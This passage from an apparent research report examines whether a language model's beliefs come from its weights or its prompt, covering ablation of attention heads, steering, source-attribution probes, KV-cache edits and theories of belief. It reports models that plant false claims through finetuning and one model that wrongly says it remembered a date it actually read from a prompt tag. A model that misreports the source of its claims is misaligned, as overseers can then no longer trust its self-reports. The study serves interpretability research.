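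Knowing how a system writes claims helps predict what the model can do with them. In the reversal experiments, finetuned models could usually supply a name from a description only if the name had been a target in training. Developers should therefore find out how a system writes claims, even though this doesn't determine which side of the line the claims fall on.

### One state for every query

The weight patches of Dherin and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that a claim is in the weights only if one fixed change to them, made before the user asks anything, reproduces the claim's effect on every later query. Their exact patches don't meet this rule because they change with the query. A saved adapter does, as does the matrix that Chen and colleagues computed for linear attention.

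An ordinary KV cache is also a fixed object that serves every later query, so it passes the rule if any fixed state counts. If only changes to weights count, the rule again depends on where the state is stored, and linear attention is a counterexample, as before. The rule does distinguish a state that the system stores from a description that a researcher computes afterwards. That is enough to reject the argument that every prompt is implicitly a finetuning run, but it doesn't clarify how a cached claim differs from a trained one.

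### Duration and number of users

For someone running a service, the natural rule is that a belief is parametric if it would still affect answers after the session ends, including answers to people who never saw the text it came from. Under this rule, a belief learned in ordinary training is parametric, and one picked up in an ordinary chat is not. Instructions that a company puts in every customer's prompt for months would also meet the rule, but a defender of the rule can exclude them by requiring that the text be absent from the later sessions.

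A linear-attention matrix is a harder case, because a claim stored in it is in-context if the program resets the matrix after each text, but parametric if the program saves the matrix and loads it for other users. The matrix contains the same numbers in both cases, and the model gives the same answers in the first session. The rule therefore classifies what the operator does with a file, and can classify two systems differently even when they store a claim in exactly the same way.

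Duration can also mean either how long a state is stored or how long its effect lasts within a session. The standard design never separated the two, but a trained starting state can stay on a disk for years and still fade within each session.

The rule is still useful. If an assistant has picked up a false claim about a medicine, it matters a lot whether one person or a million people will hear it. A regulator or developer may reasonably care more about the number of people affected than about the mechanism.

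### Separate machinery inside the model

The rule that most plausibly describes the model itself is that context and training affect the answer through different components. If so, switching off one set of components should remove one kind of belief and leave the other alone. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) supports this for transformers. The paper scored every attention head by its importance for the answer from the prompt and for the answer from training, and labeled the top 5 percent for each "context heads" and "memory heads". The two groups, found in the middle and late layers, brought noticeably different information to the last token.

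Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep these roles when the prompt changes. They asked a small Gemma model about world capitals with no conflicting text, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph that elaborated the false claim. These prompts are part of the ParaConflict collection, which Fouilhé and colleagues later used. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after a false sentence. Each number is the change in an answer's probability when the researchers switched the head off.

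| Answer and type of prompt | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 15, head 6 | Layer 9, head 3 | Layer 13, head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's answer, false sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Prompt's answer, paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Trained answer, false sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Trained answer, paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Removing either of the last two heads favoured the prompt's answer when the prompt used a single false sentence, but favoured the trained answer when it used a paragraph. Larger components were no more consistent. None of Gemma's 26 layers raised the trained answer in all three conditions when the whole layer was removed. Removing only the attention part raised it in all three for six layers, and removing only the MLP did so for one.

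With a coherent false paragraph in the prompt, the trained answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the single most effective head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24. Unexpectedly, switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14, probably because later heads behave differently once earlier ones are off.

Li and colleagues explain how one head can do both jobs with a two-layer model. Its second layer has to copy a word that followed the same cue earlier in the prompt, and also has to give the trained answer for a subject such as Poland. A single matrix turns whatever the head attends to into an output:

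$$W = C_3 \sum_{k} \mu_k\, \phi_k^\top + C_4 \sum_{s} \mu_{g(s)}\, \phi_s^\top$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the input vector for word $k$, $\mu_k$ is the output vector that makes word $k$ more likely, and $g(s)$ is the trained answer for subject $s$. The first sum copies words and the second stores facts. Both are sums of outer products, like the memory in linear attention, and they occupy the same matrix. If the head attends to the word in the prompt in proportion to $e^{C_1}$ and to the subject in proportion to $e^{C_2}$, the model gives the prompt's answer when

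$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4.$$

Suppose $C_1 = 2$ and $C_2 = C_3 = 1$. With $C_4 = 2$, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model outputs London. With $C_4 = 3$, the right side rises to about 8.2 and the model outputs Warsaw. Strengthening the fact changes the answer, but the same head is responsible in both cases. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that gradient descent starting from zero can produce such a head.

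Some heads have an effect that keeps the same direction in all the conflict types. The paper's steering method, JuICE, selects these heads using only four examples. It runs the model once, saves those heads' outputs, and adds scaled copies of them in a second run. When given coherent false paragraphs about six kinds of fact, Gemma gave the trained answer 0.2 percent of the time. Telling it to ignore the passage raised this to 10.5 percent, and JuICE raised it to 73.4 percent. The trained answer was therefore still recoverable in most cases.

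Other evidence favours more separation. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked for the heads that matter most in state-space and hybrid models. All the models except a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba used different heads for tasks that require trained knowledge and tasks that require understanding the context. But different tasks may need different heads for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than comparing the same claim from two sources would be. Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced conflicting claims through a transformer and, according to *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026), found that information from the two sources passes through largely distinct attention circuits and then coexists in the model's vectors.

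Brink and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. They made only one source available for each answer, so the two could not conflict. If the model knew a name, they deleted it from a Wikipedia passage and asked the model for it; if the model did not know the name, they left it in. On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifiers scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while classifiers that saw only the text scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Because every memory example involved a name the model knew and every context example involved one it didn't, the classifiers could partly be detecting familiarity. Familiarity is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the classifiers also transferred to two other sets of questions, with 92 to 99 percent accuracy, and to prompts that conflicted with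 the model's memory.

Shared heads can still leave a recognisable trace of the source, because one component can produce different outputs for the two sources. The rule is stricter and requires components that each handle only one source. Ordinary transformers meet this requirement only in part, and In-Place TTT fails it by design because it writes facts from the text into the same matrix that holds trained facts. A detachable adapter meets it easily, but only because an engineer put the claim in a separate file.

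### Whether the model can tell where the claim came from

People can often say whether they have just read something or already knew it. A defender of the boundary might apply the same test to a model by asking it afterwards where its answer came from. A belief would count as in-context if the model correctly attributes the answer to the document, and as parametric if it correctly attributes the answer to its own knowledge.

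Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, examined how two OLMo and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, produce such reports. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then said whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. When the document contained "Paris", the models reported the document as the source. When the document was irrelevant, they gave the same answer but reported their own knowledge as the source.

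The researchers then edited the KV cache after the answer but before the question about its source:

1. They removed the document's entries or replaced them with those of another document. No report changed in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement document.
2. They kept the document and replaced the entries for the question and the answer with entries from another run, in which the words were identical but the document had been different. Every report now matched the other run.
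3. In the two smaller models, they moved the question and answer values along a direction that separates runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. This reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of the reports. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent.

So the models relied on something that answering the question had left in the cache, rather than looking at the document again or working out the source from the words of the answer. Applying the same directions while the model was still answering could also change which source supplied the answer, though less reliably. This suggests the trace has some connection to what the model actually used.

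These figures don't measure how often the reports are right, because the study included only runs in which both the answer and the report were the expected ones. It's also unclear which report to expect when the sources agree. If the document gives Paris as the answer and the model also learned that answer in training, nobody can be sure which source it used. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) raises the similar difficulty that a model may have been trained on a document and still take the answer from the copy in its prompt.

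The rule also has clear counterexamples when it is used to separate kinds of belief. Sutradhar and Roger's Qwen3-8B took the founding date of Apple from a tag in its prompt and wrote that it remembered the date. Models with a Cartridge sometimes cited the document as the source of answers to unrelated questions. Both reports were wrong about the source, and a rule that requires correct reports can't classify these claims. The trace also belongs to an answer the model has already given, so it may be missing for a claim the model holds but has not yet used.

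### Response to challenge and new evidence

The last rule counts a belief as parametric if the model keeps it when a user objects, or gives it more weight against new evidence than it would give the same claim in a prompt. The Kansas vote supports this rule, because the prompted model gave up the false result as soon as the user questioned it, while models trained on false documents usually kept the false claims when challenged.

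Whether a claim was in the weights or the prompt did not reliably predict how deeply a model believed it, though. Models easily abandoned claims that direct edits had put into their weights, while finetuning with tags made a model defend a claim that was present only in its prompt. The coin-toss experiments were almost as hard to reconcile with the rule, because the same tosses had very different effects depending on how the prompt presented them, and all of that variation occurred in context.

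For most of the six cases, the answer is unknown. The studies that tested claims against challenges and evidence planted them with prompts, finetuning, edits and steering vectors, mostly in transformers. A test on TTT-E2E could have the model read a false claim, continue until the text of the claim has left the attention window, and then face an objection. If the model kept asserting the claim, the claim would be behaving like trained knowledge, even though a reset would still delete it. Because TTT-E2E fails to recall pass keys, the claim would first have to appear often enough for the model to retain it.

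### What theories of belief say about temporary and detachable states

Several philosophical accounts define belief by what a person or system is disposed to do, and set no condition on where the belief is located. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a well-known version from Robert Stalnaker (1984), on which believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the claim, along with one's other beliefs, were true. The behavioural definition used in this report is similar but leaves out desires.

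Suppose a TTT layer's fast weights store the information that a meeting is at five o'clock, but only for one session. During the session, the system schedules other things around the meeting, so on a dispositional account it can count as believing that the meeting is at five. The definition doesn't require a disposition to last for years. When the weights reset, the disposition ends and so does the belief. An adapter stored on a disk has no dispositions. Once someone loads it, the model and adapter together may believe the claim the adapter encodes, while the base model running without it for another customer does not.

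Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the account to language agents, programs that surround a language model with files for its memories and plans. In one simulated town, an agent whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party went round inviting every resident. The program stored each agent's observations as sentences in a file and copied the relevant ones into the model's prompt. They argue that the sentences in that file are the best candidates for the agent's beliefs. If they are right, some beliefs are outside both the context and the weights most of the time.

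Philosophers also distinguish standing from occurrent beliefs. Someone who knows that Warsaw is the capital of Poland has a standing belief, even while asleep. It becomes occurrent when they think of it while booking a train. For a model, the distinction concerns whether it is using a claim at the moment, so a claim stored in either weights or context can be standing or occurrent. A cached sentence about the meeting can go unread through a thousand tokens on another subject, which is a standing role, and a trained fact can become occurrent without any text about it. The session-long fast weights hold the claim in a standing way until a query reads it, and a loaded adapter does the same.

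Andy Clark and David Chalmers's paper *The Extended Mind* (1998) goes further and allows a belief to be stored outside the head. Their example, Otto, has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the address before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They require that the notebook be a constant in his life, that its information be easy for him to get, and that he accept it automatically. They are less sure that he must also have endorsed the information in the past.

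Fast weights that last one session do well on access and acceptance, since the layer reads them at every token and may have no separate step for checking them. They are constant for the rest of the session in which they were written, but not across all the sessions that run on the same model, since they are absent from nearly all the others. An adapter does better on constancy if a company loads it whenever it serves a particular customer, and worse if a program decides each time whether to load it, as the router in *Cartridges++* does with caches. The condition about past endorsement is hard to apply to either fast weights or adapters, because nobody asked the model whether it accepted the document.

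On all of these accounts, where a claim is stored matters less than who or what holds it. A session-long state can give a belief to one running instance, and an adapter can give one to every instance that loads it.

### One degree of belief from two sources

Smolin and Wilder's latent-variable experiments also bear on this question, because their single hidden number $z$ predicted decisions that drew on both the prompt and the weights. Giving each case a second hidden number made no detectable difference, though it might have helped if facts from the prompt and facts from training had separate influences on behaviour. This suggests that their influences are not separate, but it is not decisive, because two separate stores could feed one number before the model acts, and the experiments did not put the two sources in conflict.

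The researchers also fitted the relation between $z$ and the model's decisions in two of their three areas, such as werewolf games and social science forecasts, and used it to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions were highly accurate, even when the decision took a form that was not in the fitting data. Asking one of these models for a probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described the same decision as a bet.

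They also checked whether a belief belongs to the model or to the instance. Answers given after one stretch of reasoning helped predict answers given after a different stretch on the same case, but answers given after the same stretch were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin. Instances of one model therefore shared much of their belief, but not all of it.

Smolin and Wilder's main experiments don't compare a claim in the prompt with the same claim in the weights, but the method could. From their formula for a yes-or-no decision, the model is equally likely to choose either option when

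$$z^* = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\left(-\frac{\alpha_j}{\beta_j}\right).$$

A researcher could plant a claim in one copy of a model by prompting and in another by finetuning, then estimate this threshold for each decision in both copies. If the thresholds differed, prompted and finetuned beliefs of the same strength would lead to different actions. Otherwise, the source would affect the model's actions only through how strongly it believes the claim. Finetuning can change how a model makes decisions in general, so the comparison would need control questions about unrelated claims.

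### Update speeds, separate memories or measurement

Behrouz and colleagues would not look for a line, since in Nested Learning there are only memories that update at different speeds. The strongest objection comes from Sutradhar and Roger's experiment with tags. The original Qwen3-8B and the finetuned one read the same kind of sentence into the same kind of cache at the same speed, but only the finetuned one often held to the false fact when challenged. Behrouz and colleagues could reply that the finetuning changed a slower memory, the weights that process the tag, and that a belief depends on all the memories together. That is a fair reply, but it means that we can't predict how a model will treat a claim from update speeds alone, without also knowing what the slower memories have learned to do with the faster ones.

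A second group accepts that the boundary is blurred and wants engineers to build a clearer one. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a system with three parts: a core model with general knowledge and skills, a working memory for the present task, and a long-term memory for facts and events. The system stores new information in the memories immediately and retrieves it into the context when relevant. Much less often, when no user is waiting, it replays what it has stored and trains the core model on it.

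Their argument is based on what happens when memories share parameters. They distinguish slots, which store each item separately, from neural memories, which spread many items over the same weights. Slots interfere little with one another and are easy to delete individually, but storage and search time grow with the number of items. Neural memories stay the same size and generalise better, but items overwrite each other and are difficult to remove selectively. This classification differs from the usual division between context and weights. A trained cache counts as slots, while an outer-product memory like the one in linear attention counts as a neural memory, as deep networks do, even if it lasts only a session. They reject relying on long contexts alone because of the computation required and the declining accuracy, and they reject continual weight updates, including test-time training,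 because of forgetting.

The most serious objection is that the replay step mixes the memories again. Suppose the long-term memory holds a false claim about a customer, and the core model trains on it before anyone notices. Deleting the slot then leaves a copy in the weights, where it is hardest to remove. Dorovatas and colleagues also suggest that the system can compress or evict old records after absorbing them, which would discard the evidence of where the claim came from. They would reply that replay is rare and should teach general skills, while particular facts stay in the long-term memory. But training doesn't automatically separate skills from facts. A model that learns to schedule a customer's meetings from a hundred old emails may also learn that the customer meets at five. Keeping the original records and a copy of the weights from before each replay would at least make the mistake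 reversible.

Deleting an item from slots that hold cached vectors is also harder than the slots' classification suggests. It is easy only if the program encodes each item separately, and then the model loses the connections between items.

A third view holds that the line is real but separates patterns of behaviour, and that it must be measured in each system. A claim is parametric to the extent that a model acts on it without the text, uses it in new inferences and maintains it when challenged, regardless of which array stores it. This view handles detachable adapters, saved states and tagged prompts without a special rule for each. It also explains why claims in the weights can be shallow.

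One objection is that the measurements may be too unstable to describe a belief. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false sentence about a capital and the question. With this irrelevant text added, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29 to 93 percent in one 2.8-billion-parameter model and fell by 38.8 points in another of similar size. Post-training had no consistent effect either. Across six kinds of fact, it increased the preference for answers learned in training by an average of 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models, and reduced it by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models. The researchers conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model.

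Supporters can answer that this rules out only measuring with a single prompt, which is bad practice anyway. Smolin and Wilder's method combines many prompts, so instability would show up as a poor fit. Measurement also requires checking what the model knew to begin with. Several of the smaller models in Fouilhé and colleagues' study seemed to follow the prompt faithfully when asked who wrote a book, but they could not name a single author when the prompt contained no false sentence, so they had no trained belief for the prompt to override. In larger models that know the answer, a poor fit would mean that the model has no settled belief of either kind, as with Qwen3-14B and its two capitals.
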